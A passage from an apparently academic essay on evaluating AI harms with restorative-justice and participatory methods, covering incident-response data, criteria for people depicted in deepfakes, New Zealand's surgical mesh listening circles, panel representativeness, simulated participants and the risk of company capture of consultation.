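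The figures for victims are less reliable than those for offenders. The trials randomly assigned cases rather than victims, and in some places the researchers interviewed a victim in fewer than half of the cases. Members of the review team had also helped run nine of the ten trials, although outsiders analysed most of them. The results apply only to people willing to meet. Still, the differences in apologies are so large that these problems are unlikely to account for them.

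Victims who had been told to expect a conference that never took place were among the most dissatisfied. Similarly, a developer that promises the carers a meeting as part of an evaluation and then cancels it may leave them angrier than if it had promised nothing.

### What followed 1,060 AI incidents

An evaluator can ask the restorative questions without holding a conference. Suppose two image generators each produce one nonconsensual sexual image of a real person per 100,000 requests. The company behind the first removes the image within a day of a complaint and tells the person how it was made, while the company behind the second never replies. A test of how often the harm occurs would give both generators the same score, even though the people in the images would rate them differently.

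*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies, governments and others respond after an AI system harms someone. The researchers used 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository that volunteers compile largely from news reports. They identified 671 incidents with a tangible response, such as a refund or a redesign, and studied 200 of these closely to draw up ten types of action. They then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for each type in all 1,060 incidents.

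| Goal | Share of incidents | Actions, with number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% | Statements by those responsible (541), public outcry (95) |
| Attribution | 47% | Investigations (357), legal action (176) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines, charges, dismissals and other penalties (114), compensation (65) |
| Reform | 28% | Removal of content or recall of a product (121), design changes (112), new laws or policies (79), discontinuation (47) |

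To check the model, they compared its answers with those of human coders on 200 cases, 20 for each type of action. Its answers matched theirs 87% of the time on whether an action had occurred and 79% of the time on who had taken it. The human coders agreed with each other 93% and 90% of the time on the same two questions.

Those error rates matter most for rare actions. Compensation appeared in 6% of incidents, but in a test of 20 cases, 10 of which involved compensation, the model was right about it in only 16. If all four mistakes were payments it missed, it found six of every ten, and the true share would be about 10%, which is still low. The repository may also miss payments that companies keep private.

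The 54% for acknowledgement is more misleading, because the category includes denials. After a crash involving its automated driving system, for example, Tesla published vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. The category also includes public outcry, which isn't acknowledgement from the company. The share of incidents in which someone admitted causing harm must be lower, perhaps much lower. Likewise, "remedy" includes fines, which punish the company without necessarily helping anyone it harmed.

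Xiao and colleagues separate affected users from "affected non-users", who are third parties in the sense used here. Non-users started legal action in 27 incidents and joined a public outcry in about six. They never appear as the source of compensation, design changes or new policies, partly because the method records who carried out each action, and victims don't usually compensate themselves. But the researchers also found almost no evidence that anyone had consulted those affected about the response.

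### Criteria for people shown in sexual images

In one of these incidents, the journalist Ko Narin exposed fake pornography of real people in South Korean schools. A public outcry followed, then a government investigation into the role of the messaging service Telegram, and later a law against possessing or viewing sexually exploitative deepfakes. By the table's measures, this was a strong response because it included acknowledgement, attribution and reform.

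Suppose a student discovers that a classmate has used an image generator to make a nude picture of her and posted it in a group chat. She used neither the generator nor the chat. A new law may protect other students, but she still doesn't know who has seen the picture or whether someone will post it again.

An evaluator would have to ask her what she needs, though research on other online abuse suggests some likely answers. *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* (Doan and Seering, 2025) cites a study of harmed adolescents that identified five needs: making sense of what happened, emotional support and validation, safety, retribution, and changing the environment in which the harm occurred. The table turns such needs into criteria for the company that runs the generator. The indicators are examples, and people in her position should be able to replace them.

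| Need | Criterion | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The company tells her in writing that its system made the image and that this should not have happened | Share of confirmed cases with such a statement within three days; denials don't count |
| Explanation | She can find out how the image was made and what the company knows about where it went | Share of people who asked for an explanation and say they understood the answer |
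| Safety | The image disappears quickly and stays away | Time from complaint to removal; share of images that reappear within 90 days |
| Remedy | She gets help that she chose, such as counselling, money or help with copies on other sites | Share of people who received what the company had agreed to provide, on time |
| Non-repetition | The same method no longer works | Share of reported methods that still succeed on the next version |

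As with the welfare files, a good overall figure can hide a badly served group. If the company removes nine of every ten images within two hours and the tenth after three weeks, the median time is at most two hours. The slow cases might all concern people without an account, who had to write to a general address because the complaint form required a login. The evaluator should report times for users and non-users separately.

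Some needs conflict. The student may want every copy deleted at once, while the police want one as evidence. She may also want the classmate expelled, which none of the five criteria covers. Retribution was on the adolescents' list, and an evaluator who drops it because it doesn't seem restorative is no longer describing needs as the victims see them. The company can't expel anyone, but it could preserve records for the school or the police if she wants that, and the evaluator could check whether it did.

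It can also be hard for someone to say what she needs soon after the harm. *SnuggleSense* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tool that adapts the preparation for a restorative justice conference to a person working alone. The user answers questions about what happened, how she felt, how it affected her and what she needs. She lists people who could help and what each could do, and puts these actions on a timeline. The tool also suggests actions that people with similar experiences have agreed to share.

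In a controlled experiment, survivors of online harm made one plan with the tool and one by writing it out without the tool, and found the tool significantly more helpful for making sense of the harm. The experiment didn't test whether the plans worked. But an evaluator could ask the same sequence of questions in interviews, which would probably produce better criteria than asking the student which features a takedown form should have.

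### Surgical mesh in New Zealand

New Zealand's health ministry has tried something similar with many more people. Surgeons use mesh implants to repair hernias and support pelvic organs, and some patients have suffered chronic pain and other lasting injuries. In 2019 the ministry, a patients' group called Mesh Down Under and a team from Victoria University of Wellington designed a restorative process together. *Hearing and Responding to the Stories of Survivors of Surgical Mesh* (Wailling, Marshall and Wilkinson, 2019) reports that over 600 patients and relatives took part, through an online database, a few private meetings and 32 "listening circles" where senior health officials sat and listened.

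Participants answered open questions, including what they needed to move forward. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and then into three kinds of need: repair of actual losses, a fair process, and acknowledgement and respect. They regrouped the needs into six areas of work for a workshop in November 2019, where agencies and professional bodies agreed to 19 actions.

One woman's story shows how an account could become a standard. She went abroad for surgery that no surgeon in New Zealand could do, and left her daughter a letter in case she died. Many others also wanted surgeons at home who could remove mesh. The researchers used these accounts to describe an acceptable surgeon as someone who is trained in the specific device, can remove it as well as implant it, and is willing to report results to a register. The workshop then agreed to set up a committee by the end of January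 2020 to recommend national standards for surgeons. The description is close to a criterion with an indicator, but no threshold had been set yet.

Other demands did not become actions. Many participants wanted the government to ban mesh, but none of the 19 actions was a ban. A few participants said that mesh had been essential in life-saving operations, and a surgeon warned that a ban would harm more people than it helped. Participants also said that a meaningful apology would have to include compensation, but the nearest action was a review of rejected injury claims, with a warning that the outcomes might not change.

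New Zealand already had a national scheme that compensates injured people without proof of fault, which makes it a useful test of compensation alone. The Newcastle Herald's *Australian pelvic mesh injured women back Kiwi sisters fighting for compensation* reports that many women saw the scheme's usual response to mesh claims as "deny, defer, defend". The scheme also blocks lawsuits against the manufacturers. People in an earlier survey had named manufacturers among those responsible, but the final list included only public bodies, hospitals and doctors.

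The university team then evaluated its own process in *Healing after harm* (Wailling, Wilkinson and Marshall, 2020). Participants had said what they hoped for when they joined, and the team grouped these hopes into themes and based the survey questions on them. This is the clearest example here of injured people supplying the criteria for an evaluation, although researchers chose the wording and the five-point scale.

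Of the 423 people invited, 215 gave usable answers. Most agreed that they felt heard and that the setting was safe. The median answer was neutral on whether their own needs would be met and on whether healthcare would become safer, and negative on public awareness of the harm. If the researchers had asked only about the meetings, the process would have looked like a clear success.

The pandemic delayed the 19 actions, and the national compensation scheme apologised only after the survey had closed. But only two of the actions had included a month for anything to happen. The evaluators later recommended actions that are specific, measurable and tied to a date. The Ministry of Health's *Hearing and Responding to the Stories of Survivors of Surgical Mesh* (2021), an update from two years after the workshop, still described the work as continuing.

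### Absent companies and cheap apologies

A restorative justice conference needs a person to attend as the offender, and a company isn't a person. Strang and colleagues excluded trials about shoplifting from companies because the offender had no suffering victim to face. With AI, the company is in the offender's position instead of the victim's, and we can't assume that it will feel remorse or that a meeting will make it less likely to cause harm again. The reoffending results are therefore very little evidence about how developers would respond.

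A year after the circles in the mesh process, officials who had attended could still recall individual stories in detail, and many said the stories had moved them to act. But representatives of some agencies at the workshop could make promises only if colleagues approved them later. An evaluator can therefore ask whether the company sent someone with the authority to agree to a remedy.

Sometimes there is no company to invite. The classmate may have used a freely downloadable model on his own computer, and the student may never find out who he was. Zehr and Gohar think her needs still matter when nobody has identified the offender, and they allow for indirect exchanges and stand-ins. An engineer from another company could stand in and explain how such images are made, but couldn't take responsibility for this one, so the criterion of acknowledgement would remain unmet.

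An apology means little if the company gives up nothing by making it, and the trials show that people notice. In the British burglary cases, 96% of victims assigned to a conference received an apology, but only 57% thought it sincere. Doan and Seering's ApoloBot, a program for communities on the chat service Discord, makes the incentive to apologize explicit. After a moderator mutes the offender, the program privately asks the victim whether she wants an apology. If she does, the offender learns that a suitable one may end the punishment. A moderator checks the apology before it reaches the victim, who decides whether to accept it.

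An offender in that position has an obvious reason to say sorry without meaning it. The victim's power to refuse is a partial safeguard, but she may accept only to end the matter. Doan and Seering interviewed 16 moderators, six of whom used the program in their communities, so their study is better evidence about running such a tool than about how victims experience it.

Members of Mesh Down Under had a better answer, which was for the government to acknowledge the harm immediately but apologise formally only at the end, after committing itself to repairs. An evaluator could follow the same order and count a company's apology only once the company has done what it promised. This wouldn't prove the apology sincere, but even an insincere company would have to keep its promises to get credit for it.

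### Scale, renewed harm and prevention

Evaluators can derive criteria from listening circles without meeting everyone who was harmed. If an image generator harmed 10,000 people and each circle held 15 of them, hearing everyone would take 667 circles. No evaluator could organise that, and many of the people would not want to come. But a few dozen people can say what an adequate response would be, and the company's records can then show how many of the 10,000 received it. Scale is a stronger objection to conferences as a remedy, because a person who needs to tell her own story gains little when somebody else tells theirs.

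Taking part can also harm participants. Hearing other people's stories left some mesh patients feeling drained or traumatised, and one said that "the triggers went on for months". Others felt unable to speak freely with men in the room. Several wanted a personal follow-up call but received mostly written information, including referrals to agencies that had already failed them.

People shown in sexual images would face similar risks and some new ones. An evaluator should never need to show them the image again or make them repeat an account they have already given to the police. They should be able to contribute in writing or through a representative, or to decline. In the mesh project, the online database collected more accounts than the circles did, partly because pain or work kept people from travelling. Nobody should lose a remedy by declining to take part, so the company must remove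 the student's picture whether or not she agrees to an interview.

Finally, a good response to harm might distract from preventing it. The NZ Herald reported that the mesh process had helped hundreds of people heal, but that they were concerned about the lack of action to protect others. A developer could create the same problem deliberately by spending money on a courteous complaints team instead of a safer model.

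Suppose one generator produces sexual images of 1,000 real people a month, one image each, and its company removes 95% of them within a day. Another produces images of 20 people, and its company removes 60% within a day. The first company has the better removal rate, but after a day 50 people are still waiting for their images to be removed, compared with eight for the second. The first generator also harmed the other 950 people, whose images were online for up to a day. An evaluator who uses restorative criteria should therefore report the number of people harmed alongside the quality of the response, and fail any system that exceeds a set limit on that number, however good the response is.

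## The objection that participants do not represent the affected

The 600 or so people who took part in New Zealand's surgical mesh process had all chosen to come forward. A patient whose hernia repair had healed without trouble had little reason to join them, and some of those in the worst pain may have stayed away too. Critics can therefore ask whether participants like these represent everyone affected. The objection has three premises:

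1. Only some of the people a system affects take part in evaluating it.
2. Those who take part differ from those who don't.
3. Because they differ, they supply different criteria.

According to the objection, the criteria an evaluator collects are not those of the affected people as a whole. Evaluators usually can't hear from everyone affected because there are too many people, and volunteers nearly always differ from other people in some way, so the objection mostly depends on whether these differences change the criteria. Applicants who come to a meeting about the ranking tool may be older than those who stay at home, but both groups may want to know why it rejected them.

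### Numbers, kind and authority

A panel can be unrepresentative because its proportions are wrong. A tenth of the supermarket chain's 400 applicants had a long gap in their work record, so a panel on which half the members have one over-represents that group. A panel can also leave out everyone who suffers a particular kind of harm. If the tool marks down people who write in a second language and none of them is on the panel, nobody may mention the problem, even if the panel matches the 400 applicants in age and sex. Finally, participants may have no authority to speak for others. Nobody elected the carers' group, and the other applicants may never have heard of it.

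Fixing one of these faults needn't fix the others. Giving some answers more weight can correct the proportions, but it can't add a harm that nobody mentioned. A spokesperson elected by all 400 applicants would have authority but only one person's experience. Proportions matter most for estimating how common a harm is, the range of harms covered matters most for finding criteria, and authority matters most for making a decision that binds other people.

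### Who answers the letter

Suppose police cameras wrongly match 320 people in a year. Officers release 300 of them within minutes and hold the other 20 overnight in a cell. An evaluator writes to all 320. Only 5% of those briefly stopped reply, compared with half of those held overnight.

| | People harmed | Share of all harmed | Replies | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped briefly | 300 | 93.75% | 15 | 60% |
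| Detained overnight | 20 | 6.25% | 10 | 40% |

If the evaluator took the replies as typical, she would report that 40% of wrongly matched people spend a night in a cell, more than six times the true figure. She could correct this by dividing the number of replies for each harm by the response rate for that harm, which gives 15/0.05 = 300 and 10/0.5 = 20. But to know the response rates, she needs to know how many people suffered each harm, which is what she was trying to find out. She can't get those numbers from the replies, though she might find them in police records.

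The same skewed replies are more useful for finding criteria than replies from a random sample would be. Ten people can tell her what a night in a cell was like and propose, for example, that officers must never detain someone because of a match alone. If she had drawn 25 of the 320 people at random, she could have expected only one or two who had been detained, with a 19% chance of getting none.

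The proportions matter again if the 25 people vote on which problem the police should fix first, because those who were detained have 40% of the votes. That much weight may be fair, since a night in a cell is far worse than a short stop, but they got it only because they were more likely to answer a letter. An evaluator can avoid the problem by letting anyone propose a criterion and ranking the proposals by some method other than a vote.

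### How many people are enough

For finding criteria, what matters is coverage, meaning that at least one participant voices each kind of harm. Suppose a share *p* of a large group has suffered a particular harm, and an evaluator draws *n* people at random. Each has a chance of 1 − *p* of not having suffered it, so the chance that at least one of them has is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a harm affects 5% of the group, a panel of 25 has a 72% chance of including someone who has suffered it, and a panel of 60 has a 95% chance. So a panel can be small, but not as small as many focus groups. For a harm that affects 1% of the group, a panel of 60 has only a 45% chance, and it takes about 300 people to reach 95%. If ten unrelated harms each affect 5% of the group, a panel of 60 has only a 62% chance of covering all ten.

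These figures assume a random draw. Suppose that people who have suffered a harm that affects 5% of people are a tenth as likely to take part as everyone else, perhaps because they work nights or distrust the police. They then make up about 0.5% of participants, and a panel of 60 has a 27% chance of including at least one of them, instead of 95%. If they never take part, like the tenant who doesn't know that a landlord's software scored her, even a very large panel will not include them. Sixty people from the same carers' group also give less coverage than 60 strangers, because they are likely to have had similar experiences.

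Some panel members may also hold back. A man may not want to describe his night in a cell in front of his neighbours, for example, so an evaluator should offer private interviews as well.

### Evidence from planning meetings

Massachusetts requires local boards to keep detailed minutes, and most towns around Boston record the names and addresses of members of the public who speak. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) used these minutes to study who spoke at hearings on housing projects in 97 cities and towns between 2015 and 2017. They identified 3,123 speakers and matched 2,580 of them to the state's voter file.

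The speakers were 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other voters, and 43% were women, compared with 51% of other voters. They had also voted about twice as often. In Arlington, the one town where the researchers checked homeownership, renters made up 39% of residents but only 22% of speakers.

The speakers' opinions were even more lopsided. About 63% of comments opposed the proposed housing and under 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same communities voted to keep a law that helps developers build affordable homes. Part of that gap may not be due to who turned up, because someone can support the law and still oppose a particular building next door. But a random sample of residents seems very unlikely to have opposed housing by more than four to one.

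Recruiting more young people and women might not solve this. Einstein and colleagues found that age and sex predicted who spoke, but not whether a speaker opposed a project. They think people came because a project would burden them in particular, while its benefits would be spread thinly over many people, some of whom lived in other towns. An evaluator who balances a panel by age and sex could similarly end up with people who all came for the same reason.

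These hearings were badly skewed as a vote on housing, but they were a reasonable source of criteria. Opponents mentioned traffic in almost a quarter of their comments and flooding in almost 15%, sometimes naming the street that flooded. Supporters were more likely to bring up affordability. People who might have moved into the new homes were the least likely to be heard, and more hearings in the same town wouldn't have brought them in.

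Making meetings easier to attend may bring in more people without making them more representative. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, matched over 100,000 speakers at council meetings in 115 California cities to voter records. About 62% of the speakers were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46% of other registered voters. Most of the cities had let people speak by video or telephone during the pandemic, and many later stopped. Ending remote access reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change who they were, except perhaps in age.

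### How AI researchers find participants

Kim and colleagues surveyed 37 projects in which researchers built AI systems with participants. Of these, 22 recruited people through organisations such as charities and universities, 17 through advertising, websites and other media, 10 through personal networks and 6 at events (some used more than one route). In 20 of the projects, the researchers didn't document how they had recruited at least one group.

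Personal contacts probably matter more than those numbers indicate, because all five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said they relied on them heavily. One also approached strangers, because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Approaching strangers is difficult, though, and another interviewee described a colleague who emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting any collaborations.

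A third interviewee's team left out a group of stakeholders because including them could have added years to the study. The interviewee regretted this and thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That's right for finding criteria, since one member of the group might have named a harm that nobody else knew about. It is less clearly right for estimates, because an evaluator with 25 replies about overnight detentions may believe the 40% figure they produce, whereas with no replies she would know that she had no figure.

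Kim and colleagues recommend recording refusals and failed attempts at recruitment as well as successes. This would partly answer the objection. If the evaluator of the police cameras reports that 285 of the 300 people who were stopped briefly never replied, readers can see whose views are missing.

### What reaches an incident database

Some evaluators may prefer to study past harms in public databases of AI incidents, such as the one Xiao and colleagues used for their 1,060 cases. These databases have a different bias because they rely on news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the best known, the AI Incident Database, as incomplete and unrepresentative. Journalists favour surprising or controversial cases, only a small fraction of what they report reaches the database, and nearly all of that fraction comes from articles in English.

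*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the path into an incident database to a funnel. Someone has to recognise that AI caused the harm, someone has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definitions. The biases at each stage multiply. If a shocking chatbot reply to an American user is twice as likely to pass each stage as a landlord's unfair score for a tenant, it is 16 times as likely to end up in the database.

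The AI Incident Database's *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* reports that African countries accounted for about 4.2% of the database's records between February 2020 and July 2026, and about 1.3% of those in a similar database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa, but they may also have used AI less, so we can't work out from these figures how many incidents are missing. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that such databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

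Whole kinds of harm can be missing too. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, all described by journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms rather than by children. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone would report.

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that news is still one of the best public sources on harm from AI. That seems fair, as long as evaluators use incident databases to find out which harms occur, not which are most common.

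### Are developers and users more representative?

Developers aren't a representative sample of the affected either. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Which Humans?* that the computing researchers who develop AI systems have historically lacked broad representation across demographic groups. Developers probably cover the kinds of harm even less well. If none of a company's 60 engineers has spent a night in a cell because of a false match, the team has no experience of that harm, and hiring 60 more engineers like them won't add any. The same is true of the users, in this case the police officers who operate the cameras. A panel of ten people who were detained is unrepresentative of the 320 people harmed, but its members have experienced a harm that the developers and users have not.

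This reply shows that the objection doesn't justify leaving evaluation to developers, but not that the ten people speak for anyone else. Developers seldom claim to speak for people who have been detained. They choose criteria because they make the product and are responsible for it. An evaluator who says "the community demands" a rule claims more than a developer who says "we tested for" something, so she needs better evidence.

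She can avoid most of the difficulty by claiming only that ten people who spent a night in a cell asked for this rule, which is true however they joined the panel. Readers can then consider the reasons for the rule, which are no weaker because few people gave them. The problem of authority is much harder to avoid if the ten can veto the cameras, because they would then be deciding for everyone else.

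### Reserved places

Stratified recruitment means dividing the affected people into groups and recruiting a set number from each. In the police example, an evaluator might reserve ten places for people who were detained and ten for people who were stopped briefly. The planning meetings suggest dividing people by what happened to them as well as by age and sex.

If she also wants to know what all 320 people think, she has to weight each group's answers by its share of the 320. Suppose nine of the ten detained people and three of the ten others want the police to switch the cameras off. That is 60% of the panel. But detained people are only 6.25% of those harmed, so the weighted estimate is 0.0625 × 90% + 0.9375 × 30%, or about 34%. This is very rough, with only ten people in each group. It would still be better to publish both groups' answers than to report that most of the panel wanted the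 cameras switched off.

Reserved places correct the proportions and guarantee coverage of harms the evaluator already knows about. She should also leave some places open to anyone who wants to come, because she can't reserve a place for a harm she hasn't thought of. Reserved places don't give participants any authority, because the evaluator still chooses who participates.

### Selection by lot

Drawing panel members at random from a list of affected people prevents the evaluator from choosing them and makes it harder for a company to fill the panel with friends. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people advise on public questions, often invite people at random and then draw the members from those who accept, with quotas for characteristics such as age. One of the 37 projects that Kim and colleagues surveyed developed algorithms to make such selections fairly.

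A lottery doesn't remove self-selection, because people can decline. If 5% of those briefly stopped and 50% of those detained accept, as before, the detained will again get about 40% of the places. The evaluator has to raise the low rate, for instance by paying people and offering evening sessions. If 40% of those briefly stopped and 60% of those detained accepted, the detained would have about 9% of the places, close to their true share of 6.25%. Even then, a small panel could by chance include no one who was detained, so it would be better to hold a separate draw for each group.

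People chosen by lot haven't been elected, but everyone on the list had the same chance of being chosen. That gives them a better claim to speak for the others on the list than volunteers or a developer's employees, whom the company hired for other reasons.

The main difficulty is getting a list of affected people to choose participants from. The supermarket chain has the names of its 400 applicants, and the police may have a record of false matches, but nobody has a list of the people whom a freely downloadable image generator has depicted. Choosing participants at random from the whole population would probably miss affected people when they are rare. If one adult in 10,000 has been wrongly matched, a citizens' assembly of 60 has only a 0.6% chance of including one. Such an assembly could judge impartially, but it would still need to hear from people who were affected.

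### Spokespeople

People who can't take part, like the tenant who never learned of her score, need what Ulrich calls a witness, such as a charity, a union or a lawyer. A witness who has dealt with many cases can know about even uncommon harms. If a lawyer has advised 300 people after wrongful stops, and they resemble everyone who was stopped, there is about a 95% chance that she has seen a harm that happens to one person in a hundred. Her clients probably include more of the people who were detained, since they are more likely to want a lawyer, but that makes her a better source on severe harms, which she is likely to know far more about than a software engineer does.

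Spokespeople have views of their own. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) notes that autistic people's wishes for accommodation and less stigma have lost out to the medical treatment that carers and relatives may advocate. The carers may have been sincere and known the autistic people well, but they wanted something different. An evaluator can ask a spokesperson how many affected people she has talked to recently, what they disagreed about and whether they can replace her. A union leader whom members can vote out has authority to speak for them, though not for people outside the union. A relative or a charity may have no such mandate, and should have less say over decisions even if they know as much about the people affected.

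### Simulated participants

A language model can imitate any number of affected people in minutes, which avoids the problem of people declining to take part. Wang and colleagues tested how good such imitations are, using four models from 2023, 3,200 human participants and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They asked the models to answer questions as a person with a given identity, for example someone with impaired vision. They compared the answers with those of people who had that identity and those of people who were imagining they had it.

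The models were asked to describe, as someone with impaired vision, what life is like for such a person in America. In 18 of 24 comparisons, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what people with impaired vision wrote. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration in the same role, its answer mentioned not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because text that mentions a group is often written by outsiders, while members of the group rarely state their identity when they write. The models did better on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

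The answers were also too similar to each other. When the researchers sorted them into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or its predecessor typically fell into only three. Non-binary people, for example, described varied and complicated experiences with pronouns, whereas the models repeatedly described the hardship of having one's pronouns ignored. This is a serious problem for coverage, because the formula assumes that each new participant might bring a different experience. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that none of eight models, most of them small and openly available, matched human variety, and that generating more characters from the same model didn't solve the problem.

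Larger models don't necessarily do better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers. They compared the predictions with a table of the most common answer among people with the same details. On American attitudes, the models at best matched the table's accuracy. On values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The models' answers also greatly overstated the influence of identity. Americans' political leanings explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. A simulated panel of carers might similarly exaggerate how much carers agree with each other and how much they differ from everyone else.

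Chen and colleagues tested only characters built from demographic details, but richer information helps. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a study in which models imitated specific people after reading interviews with them. The models were 83% as accurate as those people were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later, compared with 74% for models given only demographic details. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.20 between people's answers and those of models given rich information about them. In any case, an evaluator who has interviewed the people who were detained can ask them for criteria directly.

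The newest models may also be too charitable about people's motives. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) had models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, play survey respondents and judge a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud. The models were less inclined than people to think the doctor was acting out of self-interest or wanted to harm the colleague. In a similar story set in an insurance company, 8.5 to 16.3% of people's written answers, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, but at most 1% of those from Gemma 4, a smaller model, did. When the researchers added a grudge to the story, 55 to 93% of Gemma 4's answers mentioned such a wish.

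None of these characters had been harmed, so the study is only indirect evidence about simulated victims. But a simulated shopkeeper might well be slower than a real one to suspect that officers stopped him out of prejudice. If he raises that suspicion only when the evaluator gives him a reason in the prompt, she learns nothing from him.

Simulation is more useful for suggesting harms to ask about. Wang and colleagues consider this use easier to justify than replacing people. They found that having a model play random characters with hobbies and pets usually produced at least as wide a range of suggestions as having it play a race or gender. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) describes a system in which simulated stakeholders think up risks together. It warns that these simulated stakeholders may become caricatures and miss harms rooted in culture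 or emotion, and it calls for comparisons with workshops of vulnerable people.

Simulated participants have no authority, because no real person chose them or can correct what they say. They may still help an evaluator think of harms that developers and users have overlooked. She could have a model list a hundred possible harms from police cameras and show the list to the ten people who spent a night in a cell. She should ask them for their own list first, because the model's suggestions might influence what they say.

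## The objection that the process will be captured

A panel can include people who have suffered each known kind of harm and still reach the conclusion the company wanted. Suppose the supermarket chain draws twelve rejected applicants by lot, then writes their agenda, edits their minutes and decides whether to release the minutes. Critics of participation expect this kind of control whenever a panel's conclusion matters to somebody powerful. They can also argue that a captured panel is worse than none, because it lets the chain advertise that applicants approved its tool.

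### Capture, influence and bad samples

Capture is control of an evaluation by a party whose interests differ from those the evaluation should serve. Not all influence is capture. Suppose the panel wants a recruiter to reread every rejected application, but settles for rereading only those that people challenge after the chain says the full review would add nine days to hiring. The chain has persuaded the panel if members could check the nine days, hear from someone who disputed the figure and keep their original demand. It has captured the panel if they had only the chain's word for the figure and the chain had already dropped two members who asked awkward questions. This would still be capture if the organisers sincerely believed that the two were wasting everyone's time.

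Poor sampling is a different fault from capture. If few of the people who were briefly stopped by police answer an evaluator's letter, the replies are skewed, but nobody controls them. Better recruitment would help with that but not with capture, because a chain that writes the questions can write them for 300 people as easily as for twelve. A panel of ten people who all spent a night in a cell is very unrepresentative, but it may be entirely independent.

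### What the organiser controls

A developer or deployer that organises a panel usually chooses its members, as project leads did in most of the projects Delgado and colleagues reviewed. The organiser often pays them too. The hope of another invitation might influence what members say, though a gift card is unlikely to. A welfare recipient who criticises the city's software may also worry that doing so will hurt her next application.

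The organiser also frames the question. "How can we make the ranking fairer?" excludes the answer that nobody should rank applicants. Someone then has to translate what participants say into terms engineers can use. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) calls people who do this kind of work "participation brokers" and examines how they manage the power difference between data scientists and participants. A broker employed by the chain could turn "a person must read my application" into "candidates value a human touch" without feeling she had changed much.

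The chain can capture the process without interfering with the panels if it controls which results are published. Suppose an honest panel has a 30% chance of approving the ranking tool. If the chain convenes five separate panels and publishes only a favourable result, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one to publish. Every participant would have been free to speak, and everything published would be accurate. Readers could detect the selection only if the chain had to announce each panel before it met.

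### Participation-washing

The result is usually called "participation-washing". Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned AI researchers against it in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, when enthusiasm for participatory AI was new. They pointed to older examples, such as international development projects that used manufactured consent to claim that local people had participated.

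"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes labelling images for pay and solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, often without knowing that the answers train a model. This can be exploitation, but it isn't capture of an evaluation, because nobody thinks the people doing it are judging the system.

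Consultation is easier to capture because it is short and the organiser needn't keep up any relationship afterwards. Sloane and colleagues observe that once cities require workshops before they approve a building project, the workshops can become performances in which experts ignore what people ask for. Laws that make participation compulsory in AI face the same problem, because a company can comply just by holding the meeting.

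Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes it as communities helping to determine "if and how" a model should be built. No project in Delgado and colleagues' review met that standard. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can meet it, because companies make money by extracting data and selling the same product everywhere. They argue this from a general view of capitalism and don't test it on cases. Even if a company can't offer participation as justice, it may still sign a contract that lets a panel publish whatever it likes.

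Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace the problem back to the 1920s, when British colonial governments in Africa ruled through local chiefs and so claimed that Africans took part in their own government. Most of the paper's authors worked at Google or its AI company DeepMind, so their warnings about companies can't be put down to an outsider's hostility. The paper compares three projects:

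- More than 400 volunteers from over 20 countries, in a community called Masakhane, organised themselves to improve machine translation for African languages. They voted on their own agendas and produced 46 benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English.
- Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. They then refused to give companies the recordings, and set rules under which any technology built from them must primarily benefit Māori.
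- A team of researchers created the Data Cards Playbook, a set of activities and templates for documenting datasets. Participants get defined roles and tasks.

The playbook gives the organiser the most control. Its participants can improve a dataset's documentation, but they have little or no opportunity to ask what the dataset is for. Birhane and colleagues note that a better-documented dataset could still be used in a system that targets refugees.

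Masakhane has the opposite weakness. Speakers set the tests themselves, but a company with more data and computing power could use their published work to improve its own products and keep the profits. That is a real grievance, but it is less clearly capture of the evaluation. If the company's translations improve on tests the speakers wrote, they are still being judged by the speakers' standard, though the speakers lose a share of the gains. The Māori rules protect that share, but they make it harder for outsiders to build or check anything in the language.

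Birhane and colleagues also warn that a panel convened by a private company can't replace democratic politics, especially where the state can coerce people. Rejected applicants can reasonably tell a supermarket how to rank them, but a camera company's panel shouldn't decide whether police may scan faces, even if the company doesn't interfere.

### Small groups and large ones

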